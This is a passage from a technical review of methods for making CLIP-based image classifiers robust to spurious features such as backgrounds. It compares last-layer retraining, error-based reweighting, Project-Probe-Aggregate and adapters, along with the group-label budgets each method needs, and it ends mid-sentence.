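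The worst-group accuracy of 91.3% shows that the embeddings contain information about the bird that the head can use. If they contained only the background, waterbirds and landbirds on the same background would have the same distribution of embeddings. A head that labelled a share $q$ of them waterbirds would then be right on a share $q$ of the waterbirds and $1-q$ of the landbirds, so at least one group would have an accuracy of 50% or less.

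### Plots dominated by the background

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* presents visual evidence that CLIP's features are biased. It plots Waterbirds embeddings in two dimensions using UMAP and t-SNE, and the points separate much more clearly by background than by bird type. The plots look similar after ERM tuning.

Such plots show what most affects the distances between images, but a linear head can classify accurately using a feature that barely affects those distances. Suppose an embedding has 768 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Changing the bird shifts the embedding by 4 along one direction, and changing the background shifts it by 40 along another. A linear head that uses only the bird direction will be 97.7% accurate, because each class mean lies two standard deviations from the boundary.

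The squared distance between two images from the same group averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 78. A different background adds 1,600 to the average, while a different type of bird adds only 16. A t-SNE plot of these embeddings would show two clouds, one for each background, with the bird types thoroughly mixed in each.

Real embeddings also have weaker structure beneath the dominant structure. In Zaazou and Thomas's UMAP plots of CLIP embeddings, images grouped first by background and then by bird within each background. *LiteEmbed* (2026) reports a similar hierarchy in CLIP's text embeddings, where the first principal component mainly separated broad categories, such as cats and cars, while the fourth separated breeds.

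Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this more directly in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images whose JPEG compression settings always matched the class. In a t-SNE plot of its features, the points separated by compression, and two classes were almost completely mixed. Adding a linear layer trained to suppress the compression signal made the classes easier to separate. A linear layer can't create class information, so the original features must have contained more of it than the plot showed.

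You and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that raise a chosen score. Let $A_k$ be the $k$-th feature map in a convolutional layer, a grid of activations over the image, and let $\alpha_k$ be the average gradient of the score with respect to that map. The heatmap is

$$H=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

In the last layer of CLIP's ResNet-50, the highlighted region was small and often lay on the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) also shows heatmaps from pretrained CLIP that miss the bird.

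The weights $\alpha_k$ depend on the score, and therefore on the head. A heatmap for the zero-shot classifier can show that it relies on the background, but a new head on the same encoder would produce a different map. Accuracy differences are stronger evidence of this reliance. In the same 2023 paper, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet's "baby pacifier" class differed by 62.1 points between images with and without a baby, and CLIP confused the class with "water bottle". Neither result shows whether a better head could recognise pacifiers without babies.

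### Linear structure in the embeddings

A linear head can ignore the background most easily if the bird and the background contribute separately to the embedding, so that $u\approx\mu+v_{\text{bird}}+v_{\text{background}}$. Let $c$ be the difference in $v_{\text{bird}}$ between the two kinds of bird, and $b$ the difference in $v_{\text{background}}$ between the two backgrounds. A head with weights $w$ ignores the background if $w\cdot b=0$. The part of the bird signal available to such a head has length $\lVert c\rVert\sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $c$ and $b$. None of the signal is lost when $c$ and $b$ are at right angles, and half is lost when they are 30 degrees apart. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues more generally that one set of linear classifiers can recognise every concept in any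 combination only if the embeddings represent concepts linearly and orthogonally.

Kirichenko and colleagues had found something similar in a fine-tuned ResNet-50. The class score for a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Zaazou and Thomas looked for the same pattern in CLIP's embeddings by pasting objects onto random backgrounds to make 300,000 images. With $v_a$, $v_b$ and $v_{ab}$ as the unit-length embeddings of the object, the background and the combined image, their additivity score is

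$$S=\frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{ab}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}$$

For encoders the size of ViT-B/16, the mean score was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for encoders trained on ImageNet labels and 0.66 for DINOv2.

A high score is compatible with additivity but doesn't establish it, because an encoder that ignored the object completely could also score highly. Such an encoder would have $v_{ab}=v_b$, and its score would be $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$, where $r$ is the cosine similarity between the object and background embeddings. That score is 0.82 when $r$ is only 0.34. For text, Zaazou and Thomas found that the embeddings of two separate words had an average similarity of 0.61 in CLIP ViT-B/16. A phrase embedding that copied one of the words would therefore score about 0.90, which is the score they measured.

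Their averaging experiment is more convincing. They pasted one object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the embeddings. As they added backgrounds, the average became more similar to the text embedding of the object and less similar to those of the backgrounds. So the object contributes something to the embedding that remains when the backgrounds average out.

They then used these averages as training targets for Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), which fine-tunes the encoder to place every composite of an object near that object's average. An ordinary ERM probe on the new encoder had a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% on Waterbirds. This was less than a point above DFR on the original CLIP features, a difference well within the variation between runs. Yet on their index of background sensitivity, which compares the shift from swapping backgrounds with the spread of the embeddings,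 the original CLIP encoder scored 30.4 and the new one scored 2.2. A head can therefore mostly ignore the background even when the encoder is very sensitive to it.

Changing the encoder has a clearer advantage when there are no minority images. DFR can't build a balanced set without them, but BAP still reached 91.8%. However, BAP makes the encoder worse at recognising scenes. It also needs the spurious feature to occupy its own part of the image, so Zaazou and Thomas do not expect it to work on CelebA.

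Other researchers have removed background information from inside the encoder. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) selects ten components of each model that respond to location but not to birds, and fixes them at their average values. This raised worst-group and average zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds for every model tested, without training a head. Removing background information can't add information about birds, so the gain is further evidence that the features already contained it. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies a similar idea to the weights of CLIP ViT-L/14. A language model rates how strongly each of 4,096 directions in the last four layers relates to backgrounds, and the method deletes those with high ratings.

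### Where the signal may be too weak

CheXpert is the clearest case where balanced training did not produce a good CLIP classifier. You et al. tested four methods that use group labels, each with two encoders, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 60.6% to 68.3%. All four methods used the same frozen features, so better group balancing is unlikely to help much.

The errors affect more than one group. About 90% of the patients are ill, so DFR's average and worst-group scores for the large encoder imply an accuracy between 74% and 78% on ill patients as a whole. Such mediocre performance on the majority class would make sense if CLIP had learned little about X-rays from its web images.

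Wrong labels could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose that a share $f$ of the patients labelled "No Finding" are in fact ill, and that a classifier is truly right on a share $h$ of healthy patients and $k$ of ill ones. Its measured accuracy on the "No Finding" group is

$$(1-f)h+f(1-k)$$

If both true accuracies are 80% and a fifth of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy is 68%. The one-fifth error rate is hypothetical, but some errors are likely because software extracted most of these labels from written reports.

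Taking the minimum over twelve groups also lowers the score. If the smallest group has the same share of the test set as of the training set, it has only about 100 test images. The standard error of its accuracy is then over four points, so noise alone tends to lower the minimum. Radiologists could re-read a sample of the images to measure the label errors, and testing an encoder trained on X-rays could show how much CLIP's features contribute to the low score.

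Zaazou and Thomas found another gap in a test of gender classification. They pasted people from everyday photographs onto stereotyped backgrounds, such as kitchens for women and construction sites for men. DFR on CLIP features raised worst-group accuracy from 23.4% to 66.8%, but an ERM probe on the BAP encoder reached 75.7%. The BAP encoder had been trained on many additional composites, so the nine-point difference doesn't prove that the original embeddings lacked the information. The gender labels were also automated pseudo-labels, which adds uncertainty.

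CLIP may also represent small or off-centre objects poorly. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) approximates each image embedding as a sparse sum of text embeddings. In one example, "dog" was among the main concepts when the dog was in the centre of the picture, but not when it was at the edge. Like the t-SNE plots, this method can miss information that the embedding still contains, because a sparse sum keeps only the strongest concepts. Training a head on group-balanced data and testing it separately on central and off-centre dogs would be a better check.

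### Is the last layer enough?

Some researchers doubt that retraining the last layer is enough even for encoders fine-tuned on the task. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to a ResNet-50 that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half the benign photographs show a coloured patch on the skin, but no malignant ones do, so the researchers pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group for validation and testing.

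| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 85.8% for DFR, but this figure is for the group that was worst under ERM. After retraining, another group has the lowest accuracy, 77.7%, so worst-group accuracy rises by 13 points, not 21.

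Le and colleagues also examined individual neurons in the last feature layer. DFR gave zero weight to some neurons that responded mainly to patches, but it kept others that responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. They conclude that the retrained classifier's reasoning may still be flawed, although they caution that activation maps may be inaccurate.

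Keeping a mixed neuron doesn't by itself show that the head relies on the patch. If one neuron outputs $c+s$, where $c$ is the core signal and $s$ the spurious one, and another outputs $s$, subtracting the second from the first leaves $c$. It is more worrying that accuracy on both classes was much higher with a patch than without, which is odd if the head ignores patches. One possible explanation is that the head learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since every malignant patch in the balanced set was pasted.

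Information can also be lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, combined features from every layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-50. They used balanced data to select the most useful features, with a penalty that removes whole features at once, and then fitted a linear head to the selection. Worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

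| Dataset | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The CelebA gain amounts to about five more correctly classified photographs of blond men, and the gain on skin lesions is no larger than the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from the later layers. For CLIP, a first step that takes little compute would be to use embeddings from before the final projection, then add features from the last few layers if accuracy on the worst group is still poor.

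Last-layer retraining fails more clearly when a network has to classify by shape instead of texture. ImageNet networks tend to rely on texture when the two conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on 1.2 million images with altered textures, and the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. A shortage of examples can't explain the difference with so much data, so the frozen features either lacked much of the shape information or held it in a form that a linear head could not use.

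Balancing also covers only labelled attributes. Stojnić and colleagues found that linear classifiers can recover compression settings and camera details from frozen encoders, including CLIP. If hospitals with sicker patients use different X-ray machines, for example, a head trained on data balanced by race and gender could still learn to recognise the machine.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

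The most useful next experiment would be to train a linear head, a small nonlinear head and a fine-tuned encoder on the same group-labelled images. All three should start from the same CLIP model and have the same tuning budget. Repeating the experiment with progressively more images would show whether the linear head is limited by too little data.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three perform about equally well | The frozen features are good enough, and the remaining errors come from the labels or the task |
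| The linear head keeps improving with more images | The core feature is linearly readable but hard to find |
| The nonlinear head is clearly better than the linear one | The core feature is present but not fully readable by a linear head |
| The fine-tuned encoder is clearly better than both heads | The frozen encoder discards the core feature or makes it too hard to recover |

A fine-tuned encoder is a useful reference only if its training works well. Octadion and colleagues fine-tuned a network with Group DRO and raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 73.8% on Waterbirds, but only from 39.6% to 47.0% on CelebA. DFR did better on both by retraining only the last layer. A poor result from fine-tuning would therefore be weak evidence about whether the frozen features are good enough.

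CheXpert and CelebA would be the best datasets for this experiment. On Waterbirds, a last layer retrained on group-balanced data with frozen CLIP features already does about as well as a probe on an encoder trained to ignore backgrounds.

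## How many group-labelled images are needed

DFR's balanced sets contain only 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA, but building them required labelling many more. Finding the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set required hair colour and gender labels for all 19,867 photographs. Fitting the head and tuning its penalty also use labels, but the search for rare examples usually uses the most.

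### Searching for a rare group

If a group makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, finding $k$ of its images by labelling at random takes $k/\pi$ labels on average. If the group makes up 1% of the data, finding 100 of its images takes about 10,000 labels on average, and a 95% chance of finding at least 100 requires about 11,700.

The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land among only 1,199 images because the dataset's creators balanced the backgrounds in that set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, and at that rate, finding 133 of them would take about 11,400 labels.

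The search is shorter if the class labels already exist. Men make up 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training set, so an annotator who looks only at photographs labelled "blond" will find 100 men after about 1,750 photographs. Those photographs will also include more than enough blond women, and covering the two non-blond groups takes only about 200 more photographs.

### Sampling error

Small groups also make accuracy hard to measure. If a head's true accuracy on a group is $A$, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ images is

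$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

| Images in the group | Standard error at 90% accuracy | Random labels needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.4 points | 500 |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 2,000 |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 5,000 |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 10,000 |
| 133 | 2.6 points | 13,300 |
| 900 | 1.0 point | 90,000 |

DFR tunes its penalty on half of the validation set, where the standard error of accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group is 3.7 points. If all seven candidate penalties had a true accuracy of 90% and their measurement errors were independent, the best would score about 95% on average by luck. The real effect is smaller because all the candidates are tested on the same images, but differences of a point or two between penalties still mean very little.

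Reliably evaluating a retrained last layer can take more labelled images than fitting it. A user with 20 labelled minority images might therefore fit a good last layer but be unable to tell that it is good.

### Accuracy with fewer minority images

Retraining the head itself takes surprisingly few images when the encoder has been fine-tuned. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, fitted heads to half of the validation set, about 66 images per group on Waterbirds and 91 on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for Kirichenko and colleagues, who used twice as many images. The two implementations differ in other ways, but halving the labels did little harm.

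In another experiment, LaBonte and colleagues varied the balance between groups while keeping the total number of images constant. They started with a balanced set, removed some of the worst group's images and replaced them with images of the same class from the other group. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 images per group. At the 25% setting, it had 23 blond men and 161 blond women, with the non-blond groups unchanged. On Waterbirds, they reduced both minority groups together, starting from about 33 images per group.

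| Share of the worst-group images kept | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% |
| 12.5% | 63.1% | 72.0% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| 75% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% |

The ordinary ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 44.1% on CelebA, so retraining with the first 23 images of blond men achieved about three quarters of the total improvement. Some of that improvement came from balancing the classes, because even two images of blond men were enough to reach 61.1%. On Waterbirds, ERM already reached 72.4%, and heads trained on fewer than about eight images from each minority group did worse.

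LaBonte and colleagues state that the first 25% of worst-group data brings 67% of the gain on average over four datasets, two of images and two of text, but their detailed results give an average of about 56%. The figure ranges from 7% on Waterbirds to 95% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, so the average is a poor guide to any new dataset.

### Balancing classes instead of groups

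Balancing only the classes is the alternative to DFR that needs the least extra labelling, because class labels are usually already available. LaBonte and colleagues found that this reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 76% for retraining the last layer without balancing.

Results on individual datasets again varied widely around the average. On Waterbirds, class-balanced retraining matched DFR (92.6% against 92.4%), but the validation images it used already had each class split evenly between the two backgrounds. On CelebA it reached 73.7% against 87.0%, which amounts to about 24 more misclassified photographs of blond men. Balancing blond and non-blond people still leaves men as only 6% of the blond class.

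LaBonte and colleagues also raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 66.3% to 74.1% without new data or group labels, a result they called a "free lunch". They set aside 5% of the training set, trained the network on the rest and then retrained the last layer on the 5%, balancing the classes both times. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds did not change.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Hill and colleagues that held-out data doesn't help unless it is better balanced. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network's training set and the held-out set, and kept the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out images to the ERM networks' training data. A retrained head scored about as well as an ERM network trained at the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

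They attribute most of the "free lunch" to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes during ERM by upsampling, which works badly when training a whole network on CelebA or CivilComments. Retraining the last layer then undid the harm. Exact group balance isn't always best. On the sentence-pair dataset MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

All of these experiments used fine-tuned ResNet-50 models for images and BERT models for text. CLIP has no task-specific ERM stage to correct, so the practical lesson is to use the budget for minority images rather than a larger sample with the usual imbalance.

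### The missing curve for CLIP

A search found no experiments that fit DFR heads to frozen CLIP features with, say, 5 to 100 images per group. The nearest result is for a different method, *FairerCLIP* (2024), which adjusts CLIP's representations with kernel functions that can be nonlinear. The paper tested it with 5% to 100% of the training data. It lost 2.9% of its worst-group accuracy on CelebA with a quarter of the data, which still includes about 350 blond men. On Waterbirds, it lost less than 6% with half the data, which includes only about 28 waterbirds on land.

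CLIP heads may need more images than heads on fine-tuned encoders. Fine-tuning tends to concentrate information about the classes in a few strong directions, which a head can learn from a few dozen examples. CLIP's training does not do this for waterbirds. With 768 dimensions and an accuracy ceiling of 92%, the theory section's formula for a simple averaging head gives a rough estimate of worst-group accuracy of 62% with 5 images per group, 72% with 20, 79% with 50 and 84% with 100.

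The real curve is probably less steep. For 133 images per group, the formula predicts 86%, while the best DFR results with CLIP on Waterbirds are around 90%. A tuned penalty should also help most when images are scarce. Measuring the curve would take little computation and would show how many labelled images are needed much better than the indirect evidence does.

### Learning from a classifier's mistakes

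Several methods avoid group labels during fitting by using an ordinary classifier's errors to guess which images belong to the minority groups.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) turns this clue into weights. It trains a network on 80% of the training data and computes the probability $\hat p_i$ that the network gives to the correct class of each remaining image. It then refits the last layer on those images with weights

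$$\mu_i \propto \frac{e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{n_{y_i}}$$

where $n_{y_i}$ is the number of images in the same class and $\gamma$ controls how much the errors matter. A further penalty keeps the new head close to the old one. With $\gamma=4.4$, an image with $\hat p_i=0.05$ counts about 52 times as much as an image of the same class with $\hat p_i=0.95$. On Waterbirds, this value gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is fairly close to balance.

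Qiu and colleagues found that AFR with fine-tuned ResNet-50s reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA. AFR could not balance the groups in CelebA because the second-worst group was about 14 times as large as the worst and received most of the extra weight. They also trained a neural network to find better weights from the predictions and class labels, but it failed too. With true group-balanced weights, the same last layer reached 86%.

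AFR can be the better choice when group labels are very scarce. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues found that AFR achieved nearly its full improvement when tuned on five group-labelled validation images, while DFR overfitted to the same five images and did worse than ERM. DFR's result is unsurprising, because five images drawn at random from that validation set include all four groups only about one time in nine. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR as the number of labels grew.

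Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) needs fewer class labels as well. LaBonte and colleagues' best version compares a fully trained network with a copy from earlier in training and selects the held-out images on which their predicted probabilities differ most. They requested class labels for only these 20 to 500 images, then used the labelled images to adjust the existing last layer. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA.

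It is not clear that SELF works by finding minority images. On CelebA, only 2% of the images it selected were of blond men, compared with 1% of the held-out set and the 25% that balance would require. Selecting images at random also beat class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set, with a worst-group accuracy of 80.2% (standard deviation 6.4 points). Tuning may explain part of the advantage over class-balanced retraining, because LaBonte and colleagues chose SELF's settings by worst-group accuracy but used fixed settings for class-balanced retraining.

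### Project-Probe-Aggregate

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed specifically for models like CLIP. It uses the text encoder to make a classifier deliberately biased, infers groups from that classifier's errors, and ends with an ordinary linear head.

The first step, "project", removes what the text encoder associates with the classes. Let the rows of $Z$ be CLIP's text embeddings of the class names, and let $x$ be an image embedding. The matrix

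$$\Pi=I-Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

removes the part of $x$ that lies in the directions of those text embeddings. A linear classifier trained on $\Pi x$ has lost some of its best evidence about the bird, so it should rely more on the background. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, where the weight on the spurious feature grows if that feature is positively correlated with the contribution that the projection removed, after accounting for the remaining features. The step could backfire if the text embedding of "waterbird" also points towards water, because the projection would then remove background information too.

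In the second step, "probe", each training image gets a pseudo-group made up of its class and whether the biased classifier got it right. Two classes give four pseudo-groups. A new linear classifier learns to predict the pseudo-group $g$ of each image, with scores $h_g(x)=w_g\cdot x$ and the loss

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{h_g(x)+\tau\log\beta_g}}{\sum_{g'}e^{h_{g'}(x)+\tau\log\beta_{g'}}}$$

Here $\beta_g$ is the pseudo-group's share of the training data, and $\tau$ is a number near 1. The added term accounts for some groups being rare, so the classifier doesn't have to learn low scores for them. The method drops this term after training.

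The third step, "aggregate", adds up the weight vectors of the pseudo-groups in each class:

$$w_y=\sum_{g\in y}w_g$$

The two-feature model from the theory section shows why this helps. Suppose the biased classifier relies entirely on the background, so the pseudo-groups match the true ones. With unlimited data and $\tau=1$, the weights for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land agree on the bird feature and have opposite signs on the background feature, so adding them cancels the background.

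This rule is not Bayes optimal in general, although Zhu and colleagues state that it is. The optimal rule, which minimises average error over equally weighted groups, adds the likelihoods of the groups in each class, whereas adding scores amounts to multiplying the likelihoods. If an image has likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.01 under the two groups of one class and 0.2 under both groups of the other, the optimal rule chooses the first class and the summed scores choose the second. Summing scores is still sensible because it keeps the head linear.

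The results on CLIP are strong. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy.

| Encoder | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | AFR | 73.4% | 70.0% | 90.3% |
| | Project-Probe-Aggregate | 87.2% | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50 | AFR | 48.4% | 53.4% | 76.9% |
| | Project-Probe-Aggregate | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| | Same, without the projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
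| | Same, with true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

With the large encoder, Project-Probe-Aggregate scores 2.5 points below the DFR result in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* on Waterbirds but 4.8 points above it on CelebA, where the gap amounts to about nine photographs. Zhu and colleagues appear to have taken several baseline figures, including DFR's, from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain some of these gaps. Project-Probe-Aggregate also uses the whole training set, while DFR discards most of the images.

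The comparison with true groups is more informative because the only other change to the method is dropping the projection, which true groups make unnecessary. True group labels added 2.5 points on Waterbirds and half a point or less on CelebA and MetaShift. Good guesses can therefore replace most of the group labels used in fitting, although the clusters Zhang and Ré used for DFR failed on Waterbirds.

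AFR did much worse on CLIP than on fine-tuned networks. Its reweighting set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, a fifth of the 56 in the training set. These may be too few for CLIP's features, even if they are enough for features fine-tuned to recognise birds.

An annotator could also find rare images by checking those that the biased classifier gets wrong. With CLIP's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the classifier misclassified 80.4% of the worst group, and that group made up 44.3% of all misclassified images. If the group is waterbirds on land, the annotator would find 45 of its 56 images by checking about 100 misclassified images, compared with about 3,900 images in a random search. The annotator would miss the images that the classifier gets right, so the sample would not be fully representative, but its labels would be correct.

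### Wrong group labels

Errors in the group labels can lower worst-group accuracy in practice as well as in theory. Stromberg and colleagues flipped some of the gender labels in the CelebA images used to retrain a ResNet-50's last layer. With subsampling, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.1% to 78.8% when 20% of the labels were wrong. On Waterbirds, the same amount of noise made no clear difference, as the theory predicts for data that are already balanced.

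The decline on CelebA is about as large as one would expect from the loss of balance alone. The second column of the table gives the expected share of men among blond people after balancing with wrong labels, calculated from the group sizes. The last column gives the accuracy that LaBonte and colleagues measured with correct labels at the closest share.

| Wrong gender labels | Men among blond people | Accuracy with wrong labels | Accuracy with correct labels, similar share of men |
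|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 86.1% | 88.7% |
| 5% | 27% | 84.1% | 83.7% |
| 10% | 19% | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 78.8% | 78.2% |

The close match suggests that a user can estimate the damage from noisy labels by working out the true composition of the "balanced" set. The user can also remove most of the harmful errors by re-examining only the images labelled as the rare group, here about 160 photographs at 5% noise.

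Stromberg and colleagues also tested a method that ignores the group labels. It fits a linear model with a strong $\ell_1$ penalty, so that the model picks up mainly the spurious feature, then gives extra weight to the images this model misclassifies. The method reached 83.5% on CelebA, slightly better than subsampling with 10% noise but worse than subsampling with 5% noise.

Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to train a simple classifier to predict the spurious attribute, which it can often do from the same CLIP embeddings. In CelebA, blond men are rare but men are common, so training a gender classifier doesn't require a search for blond men. But if the classifier mislabelled 1% of each gender, about 14% of the training images labelled as blond men would show women.

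### Labels for tuning

Most methods described as needing no group labels still use them to choose settings. The table lists each method's worst-group accuracy and where it uses group labels.

| Encoder | Method | Group labels used for | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | DFR | Fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| | Class-balanced retraining | Nothing | 92.6% | 73.7% |
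| | AFR | Tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| | SELF | Tuning | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| | Stromberg and colleagues' method | Tuning | 92.5% | 83.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | AFR | Tuning | 73.4% | 70.0% |
| | Project-Probe-Aggregate | Tuning | 87.2% | 90.4% |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) compared several older methods and found that all of them did worse when tuned on average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labelled data should use it to fit the model, not only to tune it. That is good advice when every group has dozens of images, but the AFR results on Waterbirds favour tuning when there are only a handful per group.

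Tuning on so few images can work only if the method is not very sensitive to its settings. On Waterbirds, AFR improved on ERM for every $\gamma$ that Qiu and colleagues tried between 0 and 30. LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF remained effective with 1% of the tuning labels, which is six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. A random sample of 99 CelebA images has about a 40% chance of containing no blond men, so it can hardly give a reliable estimate of accuracy on that group.

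Project-Probe-Aggregate might not need group labels for tuning either. Its best values of $\tau$ were 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 on the three main benchmarks, close to the theoretical value of 1. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on BAR, a dataset of six human actions in which the usual locations change at test time. BAR has no validation set, so they kept the model from the last epoch. With the ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 54.9% for an ERM probe and 74.4% for the zero-shot classifier, so the gain over using CLIP without training was only 2.4 points. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 89.0% with an ERM probe to 91.5%.

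### Attributes that nobody labelled

A set balanced by gender is not necessarily balanced by age, eyeglasses or lighting, and balancing on more attributes quickly increases the number of labelled images needed. Two classes and three binary attributes make sixteen groups. If blond men are 1% of the data and a fifth of them are over 50, finding 100 blond men over 50 requires labelling about 50,000 randomly chosen images. Qiu and colleagues point out that methods that use group labels only for tuning have the same problem, because they need enough images to estimate accuracy on every group.

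Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR with several listed attributes on CivilComments. Each comment has labels for whether it mentions any of eight identities, such as "female", "Muslim" or "black", which together with the toxicity label define 16 overlapping groups. They balanced the data according to the smallest group that contained each comment. Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, about the same as Group DRO's 69.9%, while average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. Balancing can help with eight attributes at once, at least for text and a fine-tuned BERT. But all eight were on the list, so the result doesn't show whether balancing helps with an attribute missing from it.

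*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) covers many tasks but only one spurious attribute, gender. It fitted linear heads on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings for 29 CelebA attributes, giving more weight to the groups that were rare because of their gender. More than 25 of the 29 heads had a worst-group accuracy above 75%, and the best five were above 95%. This is good evidence that gender balancing works for more than hair colour, but it doesn't show whether a gender-balanced head treats older and younger people equally. CelebA's other annotations would make that easy to test with the same heads.

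Methods that infer groups from errors may have an advantage here, because a biased classifier's mistakes can reveal a misleading cue that nobody thought to label. One such method, Project-Probe-Aggregate, improved on an ERM probe on Living-17, where each class is a broad kind of animal that contains several finer groups, such as sloth bears and ice bears. Worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 65.0% with the ResNet-50, but only from 84.0% to 85.0% with ViT-L/14. The method sorts each class into two pseudo-groups, so it can't balance several hidden attributes separately. Tuning by worst-group accuracy also favours settings that help the labelled groups, regardless of their effect on unlabelled ones.

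## Cost compared with adapters

DFR and contrastive adapters both leave CLIP's encoder unchanged, so they take far less compute to train than a fine-tuned network. DFR's retrained head is much smaller than the adapter and faster to fit, but for both methods the labels can easily cost more than the compute.

### Parameters

A two-class head on the 768-dimensional embeddings of ViT-L/14 has 768 weights and a bias for each class, or 1,538 parameters in total. The same head on the 1,024-dimensional embeddings of CLIP's ResNet-50 has 2,050. DFR's logistic regression needs only half as many parameters, because a single weight vector can separate two classes. The adapters that Zhang and Ré trained on the same embeddings have 197,632 and 263,424 parameters, about 128 times as many as the two-class heads.

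Nearly all of an adapter's parameters are in two matrices. One shrinks the embedding to 128 numbers and the other expands it again. For ViT-L/14, the two matrices have 2 × 768 × 128 = 196,608 weights. Zhang and Ré chose the width of 128 as a rule of thumb and did not tune it, so a smaller adapter might work equally well.

They describe the two adapters as 0.77% and 1.03% of the usual number of trained parameters. These percentages are relative to an ordinary ResNet-50, which has 25,557,032 parameters, not to CLIP. This suits a comparison with older methods that retrain a whole ResNet-50, but CLIP ViT-L/14 has about 428 million parameters, so its adapter is about 0.05% of the model. Zhu and colleagues also give 25,557,032 as the size of CLIP's ResNet-50, although CLIP's version has a different design and comes with a text encoder.

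These differences hardly matter in practice. At four bytes per number, the head takes up 6 kilobytes and the adapter 790 kilobytes, while the stored embeddings of the CelebA training set take up 500 megabytes.

The extra parameters in adapters don't reliably improve accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained Project-Probe-Aggregate on CLIP's ResNet-50 both as a linear head with 4,096 weights and with adapters on the image and text embeddings, which have 128 times as many weights. With adapters, worst-group accuracy was 6.1 points lower on Waterbirds, 3.1 points lower on MetaShift and 0.4 points higher on CelebA, where the difference amounts to less than one photograph in the worst group. The experiment didn't include contrastive adapters, which are trained quite differently.

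### How a contrastive adapter learns

Contrastive training begins with CLIP's zero-shot predictions for the training images. Each image that CLIP gets wrong serves as an "anchor". The method compares it with $P$ positives, which are images of the same class that CLIP gets right, and $M$ negatives, which are images of other classes drawn from the anchor's nearest neighbours. If $\hat f(x)$ is the adapter's output for image $x$, rescaled to length 1, the loss for anchor $a$ is

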